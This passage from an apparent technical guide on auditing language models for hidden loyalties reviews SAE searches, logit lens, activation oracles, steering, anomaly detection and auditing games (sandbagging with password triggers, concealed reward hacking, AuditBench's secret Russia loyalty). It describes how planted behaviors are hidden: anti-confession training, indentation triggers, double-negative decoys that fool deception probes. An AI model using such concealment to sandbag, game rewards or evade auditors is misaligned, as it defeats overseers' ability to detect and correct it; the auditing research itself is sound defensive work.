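The method also lets the auditor focus on likely failures without overstating how common they are. Asiaee mixes the planned sampling with adaptive sampling, then weights each result by its planned probability divided by its actual probability. The paper applies this to interventions, but the arithmetic also works for types of request. Suppose large contracts are 10% of the planned requests, and the model favors Brennick in 70% of those and 5% of the rest, for an overall rate of 11.5%. If the auditor takes 30% of the sample from large contracts alone and draws the rest as planned, large contracts will make up 37% of the sample, and 29% of the results will show favoritism. Weighting large contracts by 0.27 (0.10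 ÷ 0.37) and other requests by 1.43 (0.90 ÷ 0.63) brings the estimate back to 11.5%.

Adaptive sampling did not reduce the number of samples needed in Asiaee's own comparisons. The best adaptive method needed a median of 118 samples to show that an explanation was poor, compared with 88 for ordinary random sampling, and 3,800 to certify a good explanation, compared with 1,217. These medians come from five runs each, but they suggest using adaptive sampling to look for a loyalty and random sampling to confirm it.

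Asiaee's guarantee covers a quantity that the auditor specified in advance. An auditor who scans many features and reports the best must still divide δ by the number of features. Asiaee leaves a less conservative correction, based on e-values, for future work. The intervals also describe only the chosen set of requests and interventions, and don't show whether that set was sensible. If an agent proposes a new claim halfway through, such as that the model favors Brennick only for refrigerated cargo, the auditor should start a new interval for it, using requests the agent hasn't seen.

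## Searching the internals without naming a candidate

An open-ended search tries to recover the favored principal's name from the model, whereas the tests described so far start with a name. It relies on the model representing Brennick Freight even when the text gives it no reason to, for example while it processes a request that names no company.

To decide what counts as "no reason," the auditor needs something to compare the activations with. A trusted earlier version of the model would be easiest, because the auditor could run both versions on the same text and see what changed. Outside auditors seldom have one, and a developer may not know which of its own versions came before the loyalty, so each method below needs a substitute. Researchers have tried these methods mostly on models with secret words, hidden instructions or deliberately poor test scores, so what the methods would reveal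 about a loyalty is partly conjecture.

### Listing the strongest features

The simplest search ranks SAE features by how strongly they activate on neutral prompts. The auditor writes prompts such as "Which carrier should we use for 400 containers to Rotterdam?", records feature activations at a middle layer, and checks the top-ranked features for any that represent a person, company or state the prompt never mentions.

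Ranking by strength alone mostly brings up grammar and formatting. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, borrowed a correction from text search that favors rare features:

score = (average strength at the chosen tokens) × ln(1 ÷ density)

Density is the share of tokens in a large body of text on which the feature is active. For example, a "business English" feature with an average strength of 3 and a density of 0.2 would score 3 × ln 5 = 4.8. A Brennick feature with a strength of 1 and a density of 0.0001 would score 1 × ln 10,000 = 9.2, so it would rank higher.

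Here "unusual" means unusual compared with that body of text, so the auditor doesn't need an earlier version of the model. But if the auditor measures density on the suspect model, the weighted ranking can miss a very broad loyalty. If a Brennick feature were active on half of all tokens, the weighting would multiply its strength by only ln 2, or about 0.7. The auditor should also read the plain ranking by strength, where a feature for a shipping company would stand out among features for commas and lists.

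### Reading intermediate predictions

At its last layer, a model multiplies the activation by a large matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies that final step to an earlier layer:

probabilities at layer ℓ = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here h is the activation at layer ℓ, norm rescales it, W is the matrix, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The result shows which words the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

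*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) shows that the lens works on a model that hints at the word "smile" but never says it. The probability of "smile" peaked around layers 30 to 37, so the researchers took their predictions from layer 32.

In Brennick's case, the auditor might find that after "The best carrier for this contract is," a middle layer gives "Brennick" a 20% probability while the final layer gives it 1%. Without an earlier version of the model, the auditor can still compare the 20% with the model's final output and with the probabilities of rival carriers at the same layer and token. If each of four rivals also gets about 20%, the model is probably just representing possible carriers.

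The lens shows single tokens, and models usually split an unfamiliar name into several, so the auditor might see only "Bren," which could begin many words. Cywiński and colleagues also compared activations directly with the vectors the model uses for its input tokens. This can bring up words for the concept at the current position instead of the next word, but the results can be ambiguous. On a model that secretly assumed its users were of one gender, the comparison sometimes returned words for both genders.

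### Asking a second model to describe the activations

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in plain language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs from copies of the model under study. To use one, the auditor:

1. Runs a prompt through the suspect model and saves the activations at one layer.
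2. Writes a question for the oracle, preceded by the layer number and one placeholder token for each saved activation.
3. Adds each saved activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder, after the oracle's second layer.
4. Reads the oracle's answer.

If v is the saved activation and h is the oracle's own, step 3 replaces h with h + |h| · v ÷ |v|, where |h| and |v| are their lengths. The added vector therefore always has the same length as h, whichever layer v came from.

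Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's system prompt, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after the activations. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion weights and 90 for one with 70 billion. The oracles were trained only on activations from the original models, yet they could sometimes describe what those models learned in later training. In one test, the researchers taught models the tastes of 100 fictional people, gave a model only a person's name, and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favorite food. Accuracy for the open models rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it, and accuracy for Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35%.

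An auditor could run a freight request that names no carrier and ask the oracle, "Which company is the assistant thinking about?" The answer "Brennick" would be a lead, but the question assumes the assistant is thinking about a company. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrong and usually answer even when their confidence is low. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that released oracles often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong and confidently invented details when pushed to be specific. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) says that study found about half of the free-text answers too generic to check.

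Agreement between repeated answers is a better guide than a single reply. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, asked an oracle for a model's secret word ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight replies agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases met the threshold, so 1,000 cases would yield about 183 correct answers and 11 wrong ones. Every model in that test had a secret word, whereas most activations in a loyalty search would contain no principal, so agreed answers would probably be wrong far more often. Agreement also doesn't help if the oracle names the same famous shipping company whenever it lacks evidence.

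The auditor can ask the oracle the same question about activations from unrelated prompts and count how often it gives each name by default. A second comparison addresses text inversion, where the oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activations and answers from that. The auditor gives an ordinary language model the original text and the same question. If both name Brennick, the oracle's answer adds no evidence beyond what was already in the text.

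An auditor who has a trusted earlier version of the model could instead give the oracle the difference between the two models' activations, which removes most of what comes from the text. Karvonen and colleagues did this with models they had trained to give, for example, risky financial advice. From the oracle's descriptions, an auditing agent could typically identify the subject of the training but not recognize that something was wrong with the model. An auditor without an earlier version also has to build the oracle from a copy of the suspect model, and the copy may inherit the loyalty. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) raises the related danger that fine-tuned oracles can develop blind spots for specific concepts.

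### Steering without a target

Earlier, the auditor steered with a direction computed for Brennick. An untargeted search looks for whichever directions change the model most:

1. Choose a prompt, a layer and a fixed size for the push.
2. Start with a random direction and measure how much the push changes the activations at a later layer.
3. Use gradients to adjust the direction until the change is as large as possible.
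4. Repeat from new starting points, keeping each new direction at right angles to the earlier ones.
5. Generate text with each direction and read it.

According to *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026), Mack and Turner learned steering vectors without supervision in 2024 and used learned approximations of a model's layers to bring out hidden capabilities, changes of tone and ways around refusals.

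In principle, this method has an advantage for finding loyalties, because a push might stand in for the activation condition and make the model favor Brennick on a prompt where it would normally stay neutral. The auditor judges whether an output is unusual by comparing it with the model's own unsteered output, which is always available. But every language model has directions that change its behavior sharply, and a model that only knows of Brennick probably has one that makes it talk about Brennick. The auditor could run the same search on another developer's model to see whether the same names appear about as often. If Brennick does, it is probably just a well-known carrier.

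### Flagging departures from a norm

Anomaly detection scores each new activation by its distance from a collection of normal ones. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the new activation, μ is the average of the normal ones, and Σ describes how they vary. For example, if each activation had only two numbers, they might vary independently around an average of (2, 5), with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The points (5, 5) and (2, 8) are both three units from that average, but their Mahalanobis distances are 3 and 1, because the second number often varies by three units and the first rarely does.

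*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) also tried the local outlier factor, which compares the density of normal activations around the new point with the density around its neighbors. For SAEs, it counted the features that were active on a new example but never in the trusted data. This count is the most useful score here because it comes with a list of features, one of which might be Brennick's. An auditor can use a large distance to choose which prompt to examine, but not to identify whom the model favors.

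All these scores depend on the trusted data. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models that answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. The detector learned what was normal from Alice's easy questions, because in practice an auditor may have trusted data only for easy cases. It then had to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones.

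Comparing a model's internals with their norm on trusted data may not reveal a hidden loyalty. If the loyalty is always active, it is part of the norm and nothing stands out. If it is active only on large freight contracts, those contracts may stand out, but so will any other subject missing from the trusted data. Adding large freight contracts to that data would keep them from standing out merely because they were missing, but it would also hide the loyalty.

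### How much these tools recovered from models with known secrets

Cywiński and colleagues compared internal methods with black-box ones on three kinds of secret-keeping model. The Taboo models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The second kind followed a prompt instruction written in Base64, a text encoding, without ever revealing it. The third kind gave answers that suited users of one gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. The researchers mixed ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data for the Taboo and gender models. They had not done this in an earlier draft, and the internal methods looked unrealistically good on Taboo.

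A small language model acted as the auditor, guessing the secret from one exchange and, usually, the output of one tool. On ordinary prompts, the logit lens and the SAE features improved its guesses in most settings. The same tools gave no improvement when applied to the original models, except on the encoded instruction, where the original model could already decode some Base64. This control shows that most of the signal came from the training. Lists of tokens helped the auditor more than written feature descriptions did.

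When the prompts asked for the secret directly, two black-box methods worked best, prefill attacks and having the model write the user's next message. Both succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and on gender. The internal methods also beat a plain reading of the exchange in those two settings, but by a smaller margin. Almost no method worked on Taboo. The researchers explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret is present in the activations in only a fraction of the replies.

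Karvonen and colleagues later tried their oracles on the same kinds of model. On Taboo, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. On the encoded instruction, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. It also matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three tasks.

These rates are probably too optimistic for a loyalty search. The auditor model knew what kind of secret to look for, and a random guess at the gender would be right half the time. A hidden principal could be any of thousands of people and organizations. The success of prefill attacks doesn't carry over either, since they extracted nothing from Lamerton and Roger's loyal models when the auditor didn't know the principal.

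### The auditing game for sandbagging

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, which could make a dangerous model look safe. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect it. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two that sandbagged unless the prompt contained a password and three that were benign. A blue team of similar size had to identify which models sandbagged, and on which tests.

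In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. In the second, it had 80 more and could also train the models. It was not allowed to work out which original models the red team had started from, so it had no earlier versions for comparison. Its only trusted model was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

The table shows how confident the blue team was overall that each model sandbagged, and what the team's internal method found. To win, the team had to give at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each benign model, so it probably exaggerated some of its confidence levels.

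| Model | What it was | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Deception probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tests | 25% | 96% | High on many tests |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% | No usable signal |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% | False alarms on double negatives |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% | Raised by a poor baseline |
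| Yew | Benign copy of the trusted model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% | Generally not raised |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar," which was a sandbagger. It correctly identified Oak as a sandbagger, but was more confident that Oak sandbagged on a set of reasoning problems (92%), where it did not, than on the hacking challenges (75%), where it did.

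The internal method was a linear probe for deception. The blue team gave each model true and false statements, with an instruction to play an honest or a dishonest person, and trained a classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. It then applied the classifier to the test answers. This worked on Cedar, whose probe scores were high on many tests and higher than the trusted model's. The blue team didn't trust the result enough to act on it, because it couldn't confirm that the probe was detecting deception. In the second phase, the blue team exposed Cedar by training it on a single correct answer, which raised its test scores sharply.

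The false alarms came from two sources. First, the red team had guessed that double negatives would trigger the probes, and trained Baobab and Oak to overuse them. The blue team could see that these phrases were responsible but couldn't subtract their effect. Someone planting a loyalty to Brennick could use a similar decoy, such as training the model to represent a rival carrier in odd places. Second, the blue team measured its baseline of normal scores on a small set of harmless conversations, with questions such as "What is the capital of France?" Maple scored high compared with that baseline, but the effect disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set of requests.

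The probes missed Oak. Its password was the indentation of the tool descriptions in the prompt. Two spaces unlocked its full ability, and the usual four made it underperform. On tasks without tools, an auditor would have had little to find. Unlike the searches above, a deception probe also relies on the model representing its behavior as deceptive, which a loyal model might not do.

### The SAE analysis after the game

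After the game, when they knew the answers, the researchers examined Cedar and Oak using a public SAE from Goodfire. It has 65,536 features for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, which the red team had used to make both sandbaggers. The researchers ran 100 ordinary requests through each model and counted, for each feature, the requests in which it ranked among the ten strongest.

In Cedar, a feature labeled as explaining a programming error was in the top ten for all 100 requests, and a feature for careful hedging was in the top ten for 68. In Oak, the hedging feature appeared for 99 requests and a feature for rejecting the user's request appeared for 60. In the original Llama model, the most frequent feature, for step-by-step reasoning, appeared for 20. An auditor who saw the lists for Cedar and Oak might well have become suspicious, even though the requests were harmless.

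But the original model would also have looked suspicious. On the game's tests, its strongest feature was labeled as an explanation of why the assistant can't fulfill an unethical request, although the model never explicitly refused. Oak's list is hard to interpret because Oak sandbagged only on hacking challenges, so underperformance can't explain its features on ordinary requests. Those features may be traces of its training or of its double negatives. Another feature, for acknowledging possibly incorrect information, looked higher for Cedar on the tests only after the researchers shifted Cedar's scores to match the original model's on ordinary requests, a comparison the blue team couldn't have made.

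The researchers wrote that they "remain largely divided" on how much SAEs would have helped. They didn't analyze the three benign models, which came from other original models, so nobody knows how many false alarms SAEs would have raised in the game. The blue team had avoided SAEs because training one for each model would have taken too long. Results from different SAEs are also hard to compare, since feature 4,028 in one usually has no counterpart in another. An auditor using another developer's model as a reference therefore has to compare the entities found in each model rather than match feature numbers.

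### Which names a feature list can produce

Some feature labels in Goodfire's SAE are most likely narrower than what the features respond to. In Cedar, a feature labeled "Indonesian and Malay language grammatical particles" was among the ten strongest for 81 of the 100 ordinary requests. In the original model, one labeled "task list entries involving children's scheduled activities" was among the ten strongest for nine. Searching these machine-written labels for company names would also miss a Brennick feature labeled "logistics companies," so it helps to list the tokens closest to each feature's direction as well.

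A bigger problem is that the SAE may have no Brennick feature to label. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) cites a finding by Templeton and colleagues that a dictionary needs billions of features to capture rare concepts reliably. Goodfire's has 65,536 features, about 5.5% of which are never active, and was trained on a million chatbot conversations. A head of state probably comes up often enough in such data to get a feature, but a regional shipping company or a junior engineer probably doesn't. The open-ended search is therefore better at finding famous principals, much as a list of candidates is.

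The SAE may also have been trained before the model acquired its loyalty. Goodfire trained its SAE on the original model, and Taylor and colleagues reused it on Cedar and Oak, which is common when two models differ by a small amount of training. If that training created a new direction for the principal, the SAE would spread it over several unrelated features or leave it in the part of the activation it fails to reconstruct. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialized SAEs for rare concepts in a particular domain. An SAE trained on freight correspondence would be more likely to have a Brennick feature, but the auditor would first have to suspect that the principal was connected to freight.

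### The choice of prompts is a guess about the principal

Every method above is limited because choosing prompts involves the same kind of guess. A model that favors Brennick only on large undecided contracts need not represent Brennick while it writes a poem or fixes a spreadsheet. Even in the Taboo models, whose secret was central to their training, the secret was often missing from the activations when the models refused a direct question. A broader loyalty may leave more traces, but there is little direct evidence for this yet.

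Sampling many varied prompts avoids guessing, but it leaves the auditor with too much to read. Suppose the auditor runs 10,000 prompts, ten of which involve a large undecided contract, and the Brennick feature has a strength of 4 on those ten and zero on the rest. Its average strength is 0.004, and multiplying by a rarity factor of 9.2 raises its score to only 0.04, far below common features. Ranking the features separately for each prompt would put Brennick near the top for those ten, but the auditor would have to read 100,000 entries to cover the top ten features for every prompt. If a language model discards all but the 1% that seem to name an entity missing from the text, 1,000 remain, and at most ten of them concern Brennick.

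If half of the prompts were about large contracts, Brennick would appear in 5,000 of them. The auditor would see it quickly if the SAE had a feature for it. The same prompts would provide very little evidence about a loyalty to a politician that activates when users discuss an election, so an auditor worried about that would have to write different prompts.

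## How human and automated auditors choose where to look

An auditor with no named candidate to test must keep deciding which prompts to write, which tool to use and which odd results to follow up. Researchers use auditing games to measure how well people and AI agents make these choices, but only one of the behaviors planted in the studies below is a secret loyalty.

### A hidden objective that three of four human teams found

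In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue an objective called reward hacking. Language models are often trained using scores from a second model, called a reward model, which makes systematic mistakes. A model that reward hacks exploits those mistakes by giving answers that score highly even when people would dislike them. The researchers also trained the model to conceal this objective, then gave it to teams of auditors who did not know what the objective was.

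*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. With so few teams, this result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. The teams still did much better than the blue team in the sandbagging game, although that team also had to identify models that were not sandbagging.

### One agent succeeded in 13% of runs, and pooled agents in 42%

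People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, and they differ in skill. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2025) describes an investigator agent that played the same game and can start afresh as many times as the researchers like. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data by meaning and read its internals. In one published example, the agent suspected from the internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this in conversation.

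Under realistic conditions, the agent solved the game in 13% of runs. One of its main weaknesses was fixating on early hypotheses. For example, an agent auditing a model loyal to Brennick Freight might notice that the model favors refrigerated trucks and spend the rest of its run on refrigeration. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings in an outer loop raised the success rate to 42%.

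Combining the findings also seems to have been difficult. If each run has a 13% chance of finding the answer and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one run finds it is 1 − 0.87⁴, or about 43%, with four runs and about 75% with ten. If the researchers pooled many more than four agents, either the runs tended to miss the same things or the outer loop often failed to tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

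Bricken and colleagues made two other agents. One builds a test for a behavior that a researcher describes. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behavior from models without it, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviors. The other holds hundreds of conversations in parallel. It found seven of ten planted behaviors, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced. The agent that was told what to look for succeeded more often than the one that had to find behaviors itself, but they faced different tasks and models, so their success rates aren't directly comparable.

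Anthropic reports that tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to winning the game. An outside auditor may not have access to either. The researchers also tested the investigator agent on the same game they used to develop it, so its success rates may overstate how well it would do on other models.

### How AuditBench compares tools

Testing tools on one hidden objective can't show which ones work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built the 56 models in AuditBench by combining 14 behaviors, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. The behaviors include flattering the user, defending the dignity of inanimate objects and inventing citations. All 56 models started as Llama 3.3 70B and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

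Half the models learned their behavior from 3,000 conversations demonstrating it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 behaved that way. Many of the models confessed when asked. In a blog post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report confessions on about 9% of test prompts for the demonstration models and 51% for the document models. They therefore trained half of each group to imitate replies with the confessions edited out. The other half of each group received stricter training that also penalized the original confessions, which cut the two rates to about 1% and 2%, respectively.

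The auditor is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then submits up to ten guesses about the hidden behavior. Another language model checks whether any guess matches. The agent can always chat with the suspect model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also has one of these tools:

- Three sampling tools let the agent write the opening words of the model's reply, have the model write the user's messages, or have it continue plain text with no chat formatting.
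- Three scaffolded versions of those tools use a second model to write 20 or 100 varied prompts, run them all and return the results.
- Petri, the investigator agent that Lamerton and Roger also used, supplies summaries of its 50 most suspicious conversations.
- Five internal tools provide SAE features, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Honesty steering adds the difference between an honest and a dishonest reply. The other kind adds the difference between replies that open with a confession and replies that open normally.

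With 16 runs for each model and configuration, the benchmark comes to 11,648 runs.

### Scaffolded prompting did best, and mostly on the easy models

| Tool added to chat | Success rate across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded reply openings | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
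| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Each rate comes from 896 runs and has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The unscaffolded tools therefore made no detectable difference, while honesty steering clearly made results worse. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. The best internal tools were activation oracles and steering toward confessions.

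Scaffolded text completion succeeded on 58% of runs on average, but did much better on document models than on demonstration models. Its success rate was 86.6% on document models with the milder training against confession and 82.6% on those with the stricter training. For the overall average to be 58%, its rate on demonstration models must have been only about 31%. The gap may arise because document models were trained on thousands of documents about their own behavior and may well write another when asked to continue plain text, while demonstration models were trained only to perform the behavior and are less likely to describe it.

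The internal tools showed a similar pattern. On document models with the milder training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on demonstration models with the milder training, and they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models with the stricter training. Demonstration models with the stricter training were the hardest group. No tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points on them, and nine of the 12 did worse than chat. An attacker who wants to hide a loyalty would presumably choose that kind of training.

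Some failures may be due to the benchmark rather than the auditors, because a behavior that a model seldom shows is hard to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 models from a smaller AuditBench set based on Qwen 3 14B. To pass, a model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behavior more often than ordinary Qwen, with the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 passed. The results in the table come from the Llama models, so this check may not apply to them.

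Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some of their own models made up the user's next message because of a mistake in the data for the stricter training. The worst model did so in 66.3% of test replies. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. An auditor searching for anything unusual would probably have found this behavior before any planted one.

### The loyalty to Russia

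The benchmark's "Secret Loyalty" behavior is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues list it among the behaviors that ordinary prompting often fails to bring out, and the agent can't identify a behavior it never observes. The paper charts results by behavior but doesn't analyze this one, and its worked examples concern other behaviors.

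The internal tools were at a disadvantage in detecting this loyalty, which is supposed to affect the model's answers when foreign policy comes up. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracles on 50 fixed prompts, none of which raises foreign policy. Most ask the model about itself, such as "What are you optimizing for that users don't know about?" The filter on the SAE output keeps features for countries and organizations, so a Russia feature would have reached the agent if it had been active enough on those prompts. Agents with the oracle or the SAE could not run the tool on other prompts.

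Success on this loyalty might also overstate how well the tools work, because Secret Loyalty was one of six behaviors the researchers used to develop them. They did this on the models with milder training against confession, and chose the steering strength and the SAE feature filters partly by checking what worked on those models.

A search that tests named candidates would have a much easier start, because almost any list of states that might tamper with a model would include Russia. AuditBench doesn't test how much such a list would help, though knowing the principal helped a little in Lamerton and Roger's audits.

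### Features that pointed to a bias against regulation

In one of the two cases that Sheshadri and colleagues describe in detail, a model was skeptical of AI regulation when users discussed specific legislation. It had learned this behavior from documents and received the milder training against confession. The agent identified the bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the SAE tool.

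The SAE results included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems, although the fixed prompts were not about legislation. The agent therefore asked the model about AI policy and kept probing until it found that the model opposed regulation of AI in particular. The agent had to test for this opposition in conversation because the features would also fit a model that simply knew a lot about regulation.

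Other tools did better than the SAE here. Activation oracles led to success in 14 of 16 runs, and scaffolded reply openings and scaffolded text completion each did in 15. If the true success rates were equal, a gap in a given direction as large as one success against eight would arise by chance about once in 130 comparisons. The benchmark has 672 tool-model pairs, so a gap that size could appear somewhere by luck. Luck is a less likely explanation because the transcripts show the agent going from the features to the right topic.

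### Simulated users who claimed to work at Anthropic

In the other case, which is closer to a hidden loyalty, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everybody else. None of the internal tools helped, and the agent rarely discovered this behavior through chat alone because it had no reason to pose as an Anthropic employee.

The scaffolded user-message tool sets up many conversations and has the suspect model write what the user would say next. The model had learned from text about Anthropic researchers, so it made up users who introduced themselves with lines like "I am a researcher from Anthropic, studying AI systems." After seeing several such messages, the agent tested whether the user's employer mattered by comparing how the model treated users from different AI companies. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document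 model and 14 of 16 on the demonstration model, both with the milder training.

Sheshadri and colleagues don't explain why the internal tools failed, but the fixed prompts are a likely reason. None of the prompts came from a user who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the activation condition was never met while the tools were reading the model's activations. With the user-message tool, the auditor didn't have to guess the condition because the model supplied it.

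For Brennick, an auditor could have the model write hundreds of user messages and count how often each topic appears. If buyers with large undecided contracts come up unusually often, the auditor has a condition to test. This may fail if the data used to train the loyalty also included plenty of ordinary conversation. In Lamerton and Roger's audits, a related method revealed nothing unless the auditor already knew the principal.

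### Why good evidence did not become a correct answer

Many tools produced useful evidence when the researchers checked their output directly, but did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

**The agents underused good tools.** In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Scaffolded text completion reliably exposed some behaviors in document models, but agents with the plain version found those behaviors in only about 15% of runs. When agents could write the start of the model's reply, they often chose words the model would probably have used anyway. The scaffolded tools helped because a second model wrote many different prompts, so the agent didn't have to keep thinking of new ones.

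**Noisy tools distracted the agents from methods that worked.** With chat alone, the agent found the animal welfare behavior, in which the model withholds information that could lead to animals being harmed, in 60 of 64 runs, compared with 37 when it had Petri's summaries. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of them used those questions to pursue Petri's ideas, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. The summaries did help with another behavior, deferring to users who are wrong, which the agent found in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. Honesty steering had a worse problem, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent then investigated those. For example, a steered model might confess loyalty to a famous company, and the agent could spend the rest of its run investigating that.

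**The agents misinterpreted relevant evidence.** One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. One of its SAE features was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating on tests. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this, but the agents concluded that the model was flattering the user.

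A search for a hidden loyalty could easily fail in the same way if an agent saw a Brennick feature and reported only that the model knows a lot about freight. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest the gap may narrow as agents become more capable.

### Recognizing a behavior is easier than thinking of it

To save time while developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues used a quick check without the agent. They gave a language model a piece of a tool's output and a description of the planted behavior, and asked whether the output would help an auditor who didn't know the answer. As they point out, judging this is easier than thinking of the behavior. A judge who knows that a model favors Russia would see at once why a feature about gas pipelines matters, while an agent without that knowledge would come across the feature in a long list and have to think of Russia on its own. When researchers report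 that a tool "surfaces evidence" of a hidden behavior, it therefore matters whether the judge already knew the behavior.

The full benchmark is a harder test because the agent has to think of the behavior itself, but its scoring is generous. The agent can submit ten guesses, and it succeeds if one matches, even if the other nine are wrong. The instructions encourage it to submit close to ten, including guesses it has little confidence in. If the agent always submitted ten and only one could be right, a success rate of 58% would mean that about 94% of its guesses were false. This is acceptable for comparing tools, since every tool gets the same number of guesses. In a real audit, though, accusing ten companies of planting a loyalty when only one did would do a lot of damage.

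Generous scoring matters even more when there are few plausible answers. If an agent knew only that the model was secretly loyal to a state, it could list ten powerful states, including Russia, and quite possibly succeed without asking the model anything. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behavior, and the agent is told so. The benchmark therefore measures how often agents miss a planted behavior, but it can't measure how often they would report one in a model that has none.

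Other researchers score more strictly, as Lamerton and Roger did. *Distill to Detect* (2026) runs AuditBench's agent on models with a hidden preference for something specific, such as owls or Fanta. The agent is told to look for a biased preference, but not what the model prefers. Its report must name the thing, and a conclusion such as "the model seems biased" gets no credit. This task is much closer to that of an auditor who suspects a loyalty but has no candidate.

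### Internal tools did not help with behaviors nobody planted

Researchers planted a behavior in every model described so far, usually with brief extra training. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that examine a model's internals help explain behaviors that no one had planted.

Researchers ran several models on thousands of mostly real user conversations, sampling 30 replies to each prompt, and had an agent flag unexpected behavior. The agent then edited the prompt, sampled new replies and measured whether the behavior became more or less common. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short function that returns random numbers and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 replies, which showed that the original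 names had misled the model.

Each experiment gave the researchers a claim with a known answer, such as "renaming the inputs would change this behavior." They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less. A second agent then read the conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It worked from the conversation alone or with up to five calls to one tool for examining the model's internals. The tools were activation oracles, SAEs and a natural-language autoencoder, a model trained to describe an activation in ordinary sentences.

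The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma, where 0.5 is guessing.

| What the predicting agent could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Plus natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Plus SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools improved any agent's predictions, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Changing the number of tool calls didn't help, nor did having another model tune the prompts and settings overnight.

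Karvonen and colleagues looked for the reason in the natural-language autoencoder's output. The output usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behavior, but it explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only three of the 479 claims where the edit did change the behavior. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the agent could already read in the conversation.

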